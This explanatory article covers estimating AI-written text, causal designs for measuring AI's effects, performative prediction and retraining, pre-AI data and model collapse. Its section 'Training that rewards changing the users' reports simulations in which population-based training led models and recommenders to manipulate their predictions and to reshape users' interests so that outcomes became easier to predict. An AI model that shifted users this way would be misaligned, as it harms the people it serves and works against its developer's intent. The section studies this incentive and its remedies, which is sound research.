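The other main method for measuring AI use in text requires samples of machine-written text. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, brings together several studies that treat a collection of documents as a mixture:

observed text = (1 − a) · human text + a · model text

Here a is the share of sentences that a model wrote or substantially changed. To estimate it for the reviews that scientists write of one another's papers, the researchers start with reviews from before ChatGPT and have a language model generate comparable ones. From the words in each collection, they estimate how probable a given sentence s is in human reviews, P(s), and in the model's reviews, Q(s). They then choose the value of a that makes the new reviews most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. In symbols, they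 maximise

Σᵢ ln[(1 − a) · P(sᵢ) + a · Q(sᵢ)]

A sentence containing "meticulous" is more probable under Q and raises the estimate, while a plain sentence lowers it. The method doesn't require identifying who wrote any particular sentence.

With a single word, the calculation can easily be done by hand. If the word occurs in 1% of human sentences, 11% of the model's and 3% of the new ones, the best value is a = (3 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 0.2. Holzwarth and colleagues use the same equation for β, except that they replace m with 1 instead of measuring it in generated text.

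Liang tested the method on mixtures of human and generated reviews in known proportions, and its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true proportion. Estimates for real reviews were close to zero before ChatGPT, then rose sharply at machine learning conferences. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that the estimate for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing, was 16.9% of sentences. Estimates for the *Nature* family of journals did not rise significantly. Liang also found that proofreading with ChatGPT could not by itself explain the increase.

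The results depend on how well the generated text matches what people get from their tools. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024, which estimated 35% and 18%. They attribute the difference to the models and prompts the researchers used to produce their samples.

### What if people now write like a model?

Both methods use pre-AI writing as the standard for how people write without help. An author who has picked up "crucial" from chatbots and uses it in a paper she writes alone would therefore count as a tool user. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such borrowing from direct editing with AI, as do Holzwarth and colleagues. Both groups expect borrowing to have a smaller and slower effect than direct editing.

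For rare words, that is almost certainly right. "Delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 abstracts as expected, while the largest rise in "delve" in the speech study described earlier was 44%. If authors writing without AI had increased their use of the word as much as those podcasters, they would account for less than 2% of the surplus (0.44 / 27). Borrowing could explain a larger share of the surplus in common words such as "these", which appeared in only about one and a half times as many abstracts as expected. The highest estimates depend on sets that include common words.

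Holzwarth and colleagues found at least one of 251 marker words in 83% of full papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. Using this set, they estimated AI use at 68%, which implies that the 2025 figure would have been about 84% without AI. If unaided authors had borrowed enough of these words to bring that baseline to 90% instead, the estimate would be (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 50%, a drop of 18 points from a six-point change in the baseline.

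Holzwarth and colleagues validated their estimator in a simulation, where it came within two percentage points of the true share, but the simulation used the correct human baseline. Surveys are a better check, and in a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing. That is close to the 77% estimate for that year's papers, which makes it unlikely that words that writers picked up from AI account for most of the result, although the survey figure is a share of people rather than papers.

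Ren and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an outdated baseline causes errors. They built the mixture method from 2010 abstracts, and it classed 15.1% of human sentences from 2020 as AI-generated, compared with 2.3% of those from 2010. If this error builds up evenly, a three-year-old baseline adds about four percentage points, which is small compared with the latest estimates but large compared with those for 2023. Vocabulary that people borrow from AI could cause larger errors than ordinary drift, because it makes human writing more like the model's.

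One way to reduce the error is to train detectors without old human text. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on known machine-written text and on unlabelled text from the year of interest, so that it could learn what that year's human writing looked like. In the 2010–2020 test, it consistently recognised about 90% of human sentences. On abstracts from 2023 and 2025, ordinary detectors trained on 2020 data estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as their method did. Nobody knows the true figures for those years, and their method misses more machine-written text than ordinary detectors do, so it may underestimate the rise.

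Detectors that judge individual documents can also react to style when no AI is involved. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 manuscripts from an English editing company where one of them works. Each manuscript had an original by a non-native speaker and a version revised by a human editor. On originals from 2018 to 2022, which are almost certainly free of chatbot text, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Part of that range comes from using the same cut-off for every detector, so the effect of editing is more informative. Human editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%.

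A person whose unaided style changes may become more or less likely to be flagged, depending on the detector. None of these studies measured how often that happens to people who have absorbed a chatbot's vocabulary. Measuring this would require recent writing known to be unaided. Ren and colleagues knew of no way to get it except to pay writers and make sure they don't use AI, but paid writing may differ from what people write otherwise.

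### Was AI the cause?

The case that AI caused the change in vocabulary is strong even without a controlled experiment. Most of the excess words in 2021 abstracts were about the pandemic, such as "covid" and "lockdown". In 2024, nearly all were style words, two thirds of them verbs, which a new research topic would not be expected to cause. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) also tracked ordinary control words and found effectively no change in their use. The timing of the change is consistent with AI as the cause, and so is the fact that the change was larger in computer science than in mathematics.

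Most other changes show no such distinctive sign of AI influence. A fall in doctors' detection rates or a new mix of customer requests could have many causes, so researchers need to make comparisons with people or periods that had less exposure to AI. Four study designs allow this.

| Design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A tool reaches some groups before others | Events that affect all groups equally | The first groups may already have been changing faster |
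| A ban or outage removes a tool | Slow trends that happen to coincide with adoption | People may switch tools or postpone work |
| Researchers follow the same people over time | Composition change | Users may differ in ways that also affect later trends |
| People do a task without AI | Direct help during the task | Something else may have changed their skill or style |

With a staggered release, researchers can use a difference-in-differences calculation:

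effect = change in the group with the tool − change in the group without it

Suppose a company gives its programmers an AI assistant in Dublin in March and in Madrid in September. If bug reports change in Dublin after March and in Madrid only after September, a company-wide policy or a seasonal pattern is an unlikely explanation. This comparison assumes that bug reports in the two offices would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. That is doubtful if Dublin went first because its programmers were the most enthusiastic about AI, so it is better to choose the order at random.

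Countries that ban an AI tool may not provide an unexposed comparison group, because people may ignore the ban. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy whose title states that scientists use ChatGPT more in countries where it is prohibited. The study applied a detector to abstracts, so the result may partly reflect differences in how authors in those countries write. If the result is even roughly right, treating these countries as free of AI would make AI's effect look smaller than it is.

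Outages help distinguish AI-assisted work from the work of people whose habits AI has changed, because people keep those habits when the tool goes down. Suppose a marker phrase appeared in 2% of a firm's emails before chatbots and appears in 10% now, but in only 3% on a day when every chatbot is down. Direct use would explain seven of the eight extra percentage points. The last point could come from habit, or from emails that staff had drafted the day before. A one-day outage would reveal nothing in scientific papers, which take months to write, and is too short to show whether people relearn a skill. The AI-free days in the Polish colonoscopy study allowed a similar comparison over three months.

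Following the same people over time, as the Copilot study did, avoids mistaking the arrival of newcomers for a change in individuals. In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026) followed 107,418 researchers in the social and behavioural sciences from 2019 to 2025. They classed a researcher as an AI user if marker words became more common in that person's titles and abstracts than before ChatGPT. They matched these users with researchers who had similar earlier careers but showed no such rise. By 2025, users were publishing 72% more papers relative to the comparison group, with estimates from 52% to 88% under other assumptions.

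Matching on earlier careers can't account for everything that changed later. Someone who joined a large, ambitious research group in 2023 might both start using AI and publish more. The classification also has the baseline problem, because it counts an author who picked up the vocabulary without using AI as a user. And an author can show a rise in marker words only by publishing after ChatGPT's release, so the comparison is fair only if the matched authors were also required to have published in that period. A similar problem undermined the estimates of preprint output discussed earlier.

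Unaided tasks are the most direct test of whether people themselves have changed. A school might compare handwritten exam essays from 2019 and 2026, marked together by teachers who don't know the dates. That would rule out chatbot help during the exam, but the 2026 pupils also lived through school closures in the pandemic. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers could give a random half of a group access to a chatbot for several months and then test everyone without it. The speech study used a similar design for its chatbot game but tested the players only minutes later.

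### When nobody is unexposed

People who never use a chatbot still read emails, news and reports written with one. Their behaviour may change as a result, which would bias any comparison between users and non-users. Suppose some measure of style rises by 10 points among users, 9 of them because of AI, and by 4 points among non-users, 3 of them because of AI. The difference-in-differences estimate of AI's effect on users is 10 − 4 = 6 points, but the true effect is 9.

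Random assignment can't isolate the full effect of chatbots on people. If researchers pay a random half of a group to avoid chatbots for a year, comparing the two halves shows the effect of a person's own use while everyone around them continues using chatbots. It doesn't show what the same people would be like if chatbots had never been released. A developer can more easily measure the influence of its own model alone, by keeping a holdout group or comparing the data people produce after each version's release.

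To estimate the effect of AI in general, researchers can compare people with more and less exposure, but this measures only the difference in effect between them. To estimate the effect that everyone shares, they have to forecast what would have happened without AI. Such a forecast can extend earlier trends, as the excess-word studies do, or use words whose use AI probably didn't affect, as in the synthetic control for speech. Holzwarth and colleagues warn that their straight-line extrapolation becomes less reliable the further it extends beyond 2022. More data from exposed people can't fully correct for this, because the data don't show how those people would have written without AI.

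## Does retraining on newer data solve the problem?

Retraining, which means repeatedly refitting a model on data gathered since its last deployment, is the usual response to distribution shift. It works reasonably well when something other than the model causes the change. The employer in the hiring example can retrain on the outcomes of its 2026 recruits, and the new model will be right until the letters change again.

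Retraining is less reliable when the model itself changes the data, because each new version changes the data again. This is why the hospital's predictions kept jumping between 40% and 20%. Other models settle after some rounds of retraining, but on predictions that include the model's own effects. The theory of performative prediction describes when retraining settles and which predictions it settles on.

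### Stable and optimal models

In their 2020 paper, Perdomo and colleagues represent people's reaction to a model as a distribution map, D. If a developer deploys a model with parameters θ, the data the developer then collects come from D(θ). For a bank that predicts who will default on a loan, D(θ) covers both the applicants' finances and their repayments. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the model can affect both, because customers may change their payment habits to get a better score, and the bank may charge customers with a high predicted risk more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

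Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, meaning the error of model θ on an example z. Retraining chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Retraining leaves a performatively stable model unchanged, because the model is already the best fit to the data that its deployment produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each possible model is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce. A developer can check for stability by retraining once, but checking for optimality is much harder because it requires knowing how people would react to every other model.

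A stable model can still be bad. The retrained model in the ECMO example is stable because every patient who is refused the treatment dies, as predicted. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) point to constructed cases in which the stable model has the highest loss of all models when each is measured on the data that results from its own use. An optimal model can also be bad, because a model can achieve a low loss by making people easier to predict.

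### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if people's reaction is weak enough. The condition is

ε < γ / L

The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points in one dataset would have to travel to reproduce the other. Strong convexity, γ, is how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model. If the loss is nearly flat there, a slight change in the data can move the best model a long way. Smoothness, L, is the most the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, so a larger L means a less smooth loss.

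If two versions of a model differ by one unit, the data they induce differ by at most ε. The slopes of the loss then differ by at most εL, and the models retrained on the two datasets differ by at most εL/γ. If εL/γ is 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model, so after ten rounds less than a thousandth of the original distance remains.

Few real systems clearly meet these conditions. Squared error and log loss, the two most common losses, are not strongly convex for every example unless the developer adds a penalty on large parameters, and the losses of large neural networks are not convex at all. The sensitivity also has no finite value when a decision depends on a cutoff, because a tiny change in a prediction can then determine whether someone gets help.

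Farina and Perdomo repeat a small example of this from the 2020 paper. A model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is 0.5 or lower, and 0 if it is higher. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. Farina and Perdomo also cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students' chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff that schools use to assign extra support.

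### Retraining when the model's influence is strong

The 2020 condition covers only weak influence, but a recommendation system can affect what people watch more than the quality of the videos does. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies this case with a simple formula. A platform predicts how long people will watch each video, and it gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place. Let f*(x) be the quality of video x. This is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the deployed model. If the model in round t predicts fₜ(x), Hardt assumes that the average watch time is

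E[y|x] = α · f*(x) + β · fₜ(x)

The number α is the strength of the signal, and β is the strength of the feedback, meaning how many extra minutes of viewing each predicted minute causes. A negative β would describe predictions that tend to reduce the outcome they predict, such as medical warnings that doctors act on.

To retrain, the platform minimises the squared error plus a penalty, δ, on large predictions. For a single video with prediction a, it minimises

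E[(a − y)²] + δ · a²

The slope of this expression is 2(a − E[y|x]) + 2δa. Setting it to zero gives a = E[y|x] / (1 + δ), and substituting the formula for watch time gives the update rule

fₜ₊₁ = (α · f* + β · fₜ) / (1 + δ)

The model may also change which videos people choose, P(x), but the rule is the same for each video as long as people still watch it sometimes. The predictions stop changing when fₜ₊₁ = fₜ, which happens at

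f = α · f* / (1 + δ − β)

Each round multiplies the distance from this value by β / (1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges to this value if |β| is less than 1 + δ. Otherwise it does not, unless the first model starts there.

Suppose the signal, α · f*, is 1 minute, β is 0.5, and there is no penalty. The first model predicts 0, so people watch for 1 minute on average and the second model predicts 1. That prediction adds half a minute of viewing, so the third model predicts 1.5. The table continues this case and shows two others with stronger feedback.

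| | β = 0.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one update | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After two updates | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| After three updates | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.16 |
| Limit of the predictions | 2 | None | 2 |
| Actual watch time at the limit | 2 | None | 4 |

In the first column, the developer can work out β from just two updates. The first update raised the prediction by 1 and the second by 0.5, so β = 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. The signal is then 1 − 0.5 · 0 = 1, and the limit is 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. The platform could deploy that value and skip the remaining rounds.

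At the limit, the model correctly predicts that people will watch for 2 minutes, but 1 of those minutes is the effect of its own prediction. If the platform used the prediction to measure the video's quality, it would overestimate the quality by a factor of two. Convergence does not mean that a model accurately describes what people would do without it. The platform would not discover the mistake by checking predictions against new viewing data, because the two match.

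With β = 1.5 and no penalty, each predicted minute causes a minute and a half of viewing, so the predictions grow without limit. A penalty of δ = 1 reduces the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75, and the predictions settle at 2. But people then watch for 1 + 1.5 · 2 = 4 minutes, twice what the model predicts. Developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data. Here the penalty limits the feedback but makes the predictions too low.

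Hardt argues that the ranking is the useful result of retraining and that the absolute numbers are less trustworthy. If β is the same for every video and retraining converges, a video with twice the signal gets twice the prediction. If the platform needs only a ranking, it can rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. The predictions then converge to values proportional to the signal for any positive β, however large, unless the first model was exactly the reverse of the signal.

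Convergence can be slow, however. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. The proof guarantees that a measure of the remaining error shrinks by at least a tenth per round, so removing nine tenths of it can take up to 22 rounds, or almost two years with monthly retraining. Users' tastes would have to stay the same throughout.

The ranking can also be wrong if feedback differs between videos. Suppose one video has a signal of 1 and a β of 0.5, while a better one has a signal of 1.2 and a β of 0.2, perhaps because a prominent place attracts fewer extra viewers to it. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 2 for the worse video and 1.5 for the better one. A penalty greater than 1 would correct the order in this case, but the platform would have to know that it needed one.

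Outside influences, including other AI systems, also interfere with the calculation of β. Suppose β is still 0.5 but the signal rises from 1 to 1.2 after the first update because chatbots have started recommending the video's subject. The second update then gives a prediction of 1.7. The developer would calculate a β of 0.7 and a limit of 3.3, but the true limit is now 2.4. Hardt shows that, in general, two updates do not identify the feedback if the signal or the feedback is changing.

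Outside change disrupts retraining less than it disrupts this calculation. If the signal and the feedback eventually stop changing, and the feedback stays below 1 + δ, the model reaches the new limit from any starting point. If they keep changing, the model lags behind. In the first example, if the signal rises by 0.1 minutes per round, predictions eventually rise by 0.2 minutes per round and stay 0.2 minutes below the actual watch time.

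Hardt's results suggest that strong feedback does not necessarily make retraining unstable. They are theorems based on assumed formulas for how people respond, and the paper does not test them on a real platform. How well they describe a particular platform depends on whether people's responses there resemble the formulas.

### Choosing among many versions at random

Farina and Perdomo guarantee a kind of stability however people react, even when a cutoff makes them react abruptly. The developer keeps every version of the model and picks one at random for each deployment. This mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

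Their main theorem is that any "no-regret" algorithm produces such a mixture. Regret is the algorithm's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, and an algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round falls to zero as T grows. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model in small steps, has this property for convex losses within a limited range of parameters, even against an opponent who sees the current model and then picks the worst possible example. People who react to a model can't be worse than that opponent, so the proof doesn't need to restrict how they react.

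Retraining also qualifies if the loss is strongly convex and the developer trains on data from all rounds, not just the latest. In the cutoff example, this changes the predictions from 0, 1, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, approaching 0.5. But the outcomes still alternate between 0 and 1, because the later predictions alternate between the cutoff and just above it. The developer has no reason to switch to another fixed model, but the people affected are treated as inconsistently as before.

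The method can also require a great many versions. For convex losses, Farina and Perdomo's guarantee improves with the square root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many deployments. They reduce this cost in a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), with an algorithm that repeatedly cuts away parts of the space of possible models. Apart from constants and smaller factors, it needs

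deployments ≈ d · ln(1/τ)

where d is the number of parameters and τ is how much the loss could still fall by switching to the best single model. With 10 parameters and a τ of 0.001, this is about 70 deployments, compared with about a million for the earlier method under the same rough calculation. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when τ is small.

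They estimate that a large social media platform might be able to release a new version only a few dozen times a year, so even 70 releases could take two years. The number of releases needed also grows with d, so the guarantee is of little practical use for a language model with billions of parameters. A video platform can easily choose a version at random, but a hospital that did the same would have to explain why two identical patients got different predictions.

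If people's influence is weak enough to satisfy the 2020 condition, the developer can avoid randomising by averaging the parameters of all the versions in the mixture. The second paper proves that this average is a stable model, even when ε equals γ/L. For stronger influence, the paper cites a 2026 result that finding a single stable model is computationally hard in general. Researchers know of no efficient method and doubt that one exists.

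### Changing people makes it harder to learn about them

Developers often try a model on a small group before giving it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a model that keeps learning from the first group will work on the wider population. They find that the more the model changes the first group, the less the developer can guarantee about how well it will work for everyone else.

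In the worst case, the people who supply the new data and the people the model is later used on react to its predictions in opposite ways. For example, a navigation company might test its route predictions on drivers in San Francisco who trust the app and behave as it predicts. Drivers in the rest of the Bay Area might then avoid the roads where the app predicts traffic, making the predictions wrong. Retraining on San Francisco data would not prepare the company for this, because its model would seem to work well there.

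Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with German employment records. Job centres may use a model to find people at high risk of long-term unemployment and offer them job training. If the job training works, later records no longer show that risk, as with treatment in the hospital example. The researchers found that 1,816 (3%) of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012 had a change in at least one recorded characteristic within 14 days. They then calculated how much worse a model retrained on the changed records could do on the original population than on its own training data.

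With 95% confidence, the average log loss on the original population is at most 0.30 higher. For comparison, a model that assigns everyone a 50% chance has a log loss of 0.69. Almost all of the 0.30 came from the 3% of people who had changed, and only 0.01 from the limited sample size. The researchers had no records of real predictions, so they can't say that a model caused the changes. The actual increase could also be far smaller than 0.30.

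In a second exercise with 41,585 people, Rodemann and colleagues simulated job centres that offered training to between 1% and 50% of the sample, starting with those at highest predicted risk. They assumed that everyone who took part found a job. The guarantee for the rest of Germany weakened as the job centres trained more people. This is not a reason to train fewer people, since the predictions were made to help them.

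One result from Rodemann and colleagues seems to be a reason not to retrain at all. Of all the versions a developer trains on a group its model is changing, the original has the tightest guarantee for the wider population. Each further round can move the data, and therefore the model, away from how people were before. Rodemann and colleagues advise using the original model for new people and the later data to estimate how many of them will react to it.

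That advice assumes that the model's own predictions are the only thing changing the data. An employer that followed it would still use its 2021 model and keep overrating tailored letters. The employer has to retrain to account for ChatGPT's effect on letters, even though retraining also brings more of its model's influence into the data.

### People remember earlier models

A model's effects on people can outlast the model. A podcaster who picked up a word from GPT-3.5 may keep using it after OpenAI has replaced the model, and a doctor who has lost some skill doesn't regain it when the hospital installs new software. In the basic theory, people react to each model as if it were the first one they had met, which is unrealistic for people whom AI has already influenced.

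One extension of the theory, which Farina and Perdomo attribute to Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), lets the population change gradually:

Dₜ = (1 − κ) · Dₜ₋₁ + κ · D(θₜ)

Here κ is the fraction of the full reaction that happens in one round. If κ is 0.2, the population moves a fifth of the way towards its full reaction to the current model each round. If the developer then withdraws the model, 80% of its effect remains after one round and 11% after ten.

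This can lead a developer to underestimate its influence. Suppose the video platform again has a signal of 1 and a β of 0.5, but viewers react at this slower rate. The first update still raises the prediction from 0 to 1. By the second update, viewers have shown only a fifth of their reaction, so the prediction rises to 1.1 instead of 1.5. The two-update calculation then gives a β of 0.1, a fifth of the true value, and a limit of 1.1. But the predictions keep rising, reaching 1.6 after ten updates and approaching a limit of 2.

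The formula assumes that old influence fades at a steady rate, which may be wrong for skills that people have to practise. Farina and Perdomo's no-regret guarantee holds for memory of any kind, because it allows the data to depend on every earlier model. But it compares models only on the data people actually produced. If years of using a system had made programmers worse at finding bugs, the guarantee could still hold, but the developer would not learn how well the programmers would have worked with a different system.

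### Other developers are retraining too

The people behind one developer's data usually react to other developers' models as well. Navigation apps jointly affect traffic, for example. A condition from Narang and colleagues (2023), which Farina and Perdomo quote, extends the 2020 result to several developers. Let rᵢ be developer i's own value of εL/γ, the ratio that has to be below 1 when there is only one. Retraining by all of them converges if

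√(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) < 1

With six developers who each have a ratio of 0.4, the left side is 0.98. A seventh raises it to 1.06, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though each developer alone would be well within the limit. Retraining might still settle.

Farina and Perdomo prove that the no-regret approach avoids this limit too. If every developer uses a no-regret algorithm, the models they deployed over all the rounds form a jointly stable mixture, however many developers there are, meaning that no developer could have lowered its own loss by switching to one fixed model while the data stayed the same. The result doesn't help a small employer separate its own influence from ChatGPT's, and it doesn't imply that the joint effect on people is harmless.

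Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, try to describe such effects for society as a whole by modelling how human cognitive capacity, data quality and the capability of AI models change over time. In the model, greater reliance on AI reduces people's capacity, which lowers the quality of the data and so limits the next AI models. Depending on the simulation's settings, all three quantities grow, all three level off, or human capacity and data quality decline while the AI models settle at a low level of diversity. They report a critical level of reliance beyond which the decline begins.

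The equations don't support a sudden threshold of this kind. Human capacity, H, changes according to

dH/dt = a · (1 − u) − b · u · H + r

where u is the degree of reliance on AI, a is the growth that comes from people thinking for themselves, b is the loss from handing tasks to AI, and r is outside help such as education. The capability of the AI models does not appear in this equation, and u is a fixed setting. Better models therefore never make people rely on them more, although that feedback is central to the argument. For any fixed reliance above zero, H moves towards

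H = (a · (1 − u) + r) / (b · u)

With a = b = 1 and no outside help, this gives 3 when u is 0.25, 1 when it is 0.5 and 0.33 when it is 0.75. People's capacity falls steadily as reliance grows, with no tipping point. The same is true of the full system with the simple relations used in the simulations. That system has a single stable resting point for every positive level of reliance.

Wu and colleagues call their work conceptual and say they have not validated the model quantitatively, so it is not evidence that a collapse is under way or likely. It does give researchers some predictions to check, for example, that people who rely more on AI write with a smaller range of words.

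### Training that rewards changing the users

Ordinary retraining fits the new model to existing data without accounting for how that model will change later data. Other training procedures can reward a model for causing those changes, even if the developer never asked for them. Krueger and colleagues tested this in three small simulations.

In a simple example, a model predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of 0 and normally a variance of 1. If its prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Predicting 0 for both gives an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number every round raises the error on that number to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

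The stable model predicts 0 for both numbers, because both still average 0 whatever the model predicts. The optimal model predicts one number badly because doing so makes the other number predictable. In this example, a developer who wants a model to describe the world without manipulating it should prefer the stable model.

Krueger and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent almost never learned the manipulative prediction. They then kept the same loss but added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Many of the resulting learners did learn to manipulate. A learner that happened to make the manipulative prediction in one round had a lower error in the next, so the selection step was more likely to copy it.

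The second simulation was a game in which cooperating reduced a learner's reward by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximise only the current reward, so they should never have cooperated. With population-based training they often did, especially in large populations with short intervals between selections.

Q-learning, a different method that estimates the value of each move from past rewards, failed in three of the five runs shown, even without any selection between learners. The learner usually repeated its previous move, so it tended to be cooperating again when the delayed points from earlier cooperation arrived. This made cooperation look better for the current round than it was. Setting a learner to ignore the future is therefore not always enough to remove the incentive.

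The third simulation modelled a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its subject, which is concept shift. Users were also more likely to come back if the top article matched their interests, and this changed the mix of users, which is covariate shift. Krueger and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without it. With it, the recommender became accurate sooner, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

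Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained this way also changed users more than equally accurate ones trained normally. Below that level they changed users less, so apparently only fairly good predictors could benefit from the incentive. The researchers had built the users' reactions into the simulation, so it can't show how easily real readers change, but it does show that the choice of training procedure can strengthen an existing effect. Companies that test several versions of a recommender and keep whichever has the best results after some months may be making a similar selection without realising it.

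The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between separate copies of the environment. With 20 learners and 20 groups of users, each learner would serve a different group at every step. If it made one group easier to predict, the next learner would benefit, so selection would no longer favour the learner responsible. Context swapping reduced manipulation to nearly normal levels in the first two simulations, although with ten learners and selection after every step, as many as 20% of moves in the game were still cooperative. It did not work well in the news recommender. The method also assumes that what happens in one group does not affect the others, but on a real platform, users in different groups talk to one another.

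## What is data from before AI still good for?

Whether to use old or new records depends on the purpose, because old records describe people before AI systems influenced them and new records include that influence. An employer that wants to know what a tailored cover letter indicates about an applicant in 2026 needs letters from 2026, but a hospital that wants to know how patients fare without a model's warnings needs records from before the warnings began. A developer of language models can use both old and new text, because it usually wants current knowledge and the full variety of human writing.

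### Text that nobody can collect again

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the web contains text from language models, using a sample of 5.1 million pages from copies of the web that the organisation Common Crawl made between 2019 and August 2026. Developers take much of their training text from these copies. In the latest copy, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had generated or revised, compared with almost none before 2022. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

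The estimate itself relies on the old copies. Hardly any page from 2021 could have contained AI-generated text, so the share of those pages that a detector flags shows how often it mistakes human writing on the web for AI writing. Visokay and colleagues used this to correct their estimate. Their correction is similar to how the word-based methods described earlier allow for marker words in human text, but it uses error rates that vary with the language, the kind of site and the length of the text.

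A copy that Common Crawl made of a web page in 2021 can't contain anything from ChatGPT. Text can't be newer than the copy it appears in, so old copies are dependable as pre-AI data. Downloading the same pages again today would not replace the archive, because a page first published in 2019 may have since gained text from a chatbot. The date of a new copy is little help in dating its text, much of which people wrote years earlier.

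A developer could train only on text collected before late 2022, but the resulting model would lack information about later events, laws and products, and about words that people have started using since. It would also lack examples of how people respond to chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examines 138,000 ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. The share in which the user followed at least one suggestion they hadn't asked for rose from about 11% to almost 50%, mainly after the release of GPT-4o, though this may be because the newer model made more suggestions.

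Selecting text by source instead of date has a different drawback, because the selection itself changes the composition of the data. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 11.6% of pages on the web's best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected. But the best-connected sites hold only 2.7% of pages. The least connected include many small businesses and personal sites, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. A developer that kept only the top sites would more than halve the share of AI text, but it would also lose most of these people's writing.

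### Making old records resemble new users

Importance reweighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, can adjust an archive to today's mix of requests. Each kind of request is weighted by its current share divided by its share in the archive. Shares from the Copilot study described earlier can illustrate the calculation. Both of the study's periods fall in 2024, after ChatGPT's release, so its older conversations are not pre-AI data, but the calculation would be the same for an archive that was.

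| Purpose of the conversation | First ten days | Last ten days | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% | 0.79 |
| Gathering information for a task | 12.7% | 19.2% | 1.51 |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% | 1.90 |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.32 |
| Everything else | 13.5% | 18.3% | 1.36 |

Weighting makes the old data less informative because a few examples count for more than the rest. A common approximation divides the number of examples by the average squared weight, which is 1.15 here, so 1,000 old conversations are about as informative as 870 unweighted ones. This loss is small but grows quickly as the shift gets larger. If some kind of request went from 0.1% of conversations to 10%, each old example of it would need a weight of 100, and 10,000 old conversations would be only about as informative as 925 unweighted ones. If nobody had made such requests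 before, weighting couldn't help because there would be no old examples to weight.

The weights also depend on how well the developer can tell one kind of request from another. Hicke and Tomlinson had GPT-4o-mini classify each conversation by purpose. Suppose it recognised 80% of the requests for text and mistook 5% of other conversations for them. The observed shares of 6.1% and 11.6% would then mean true shares of 1.5% and 8.8%, and the correct weight would be 6 rather than the 1.90 given by the observed shares.

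As with the tailored letters, even perfect weights can't correct concept shift. For example, people who asked for text in April might have wanted a finished letter, while people who ask in September might want a rough draft to rework. On Copilot, most of the change came from new users and individuals changed little, which favours weighting. But the categories are too broad to show whether people within each one still wanted the same thing.

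### How model collapse happens

New text contains output from earlier models, and training on it repeatedly can cause model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the two stages that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues distinguished. In early collapse, a model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output narrows until it no longer reflects the variety of the original data.

Rare content can disappear by chance alone. Suppose a phrase occurs in one document in 1,000, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 documents. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, and the next model learns only from 1,000 documents that the previous one wrote, a phrase that drops out once can't return. The chance that it has vanished after ten rounds is 84%. Real models don't copy frequencies exactly, and their errors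 do further damage by introducing text that no person would have written.

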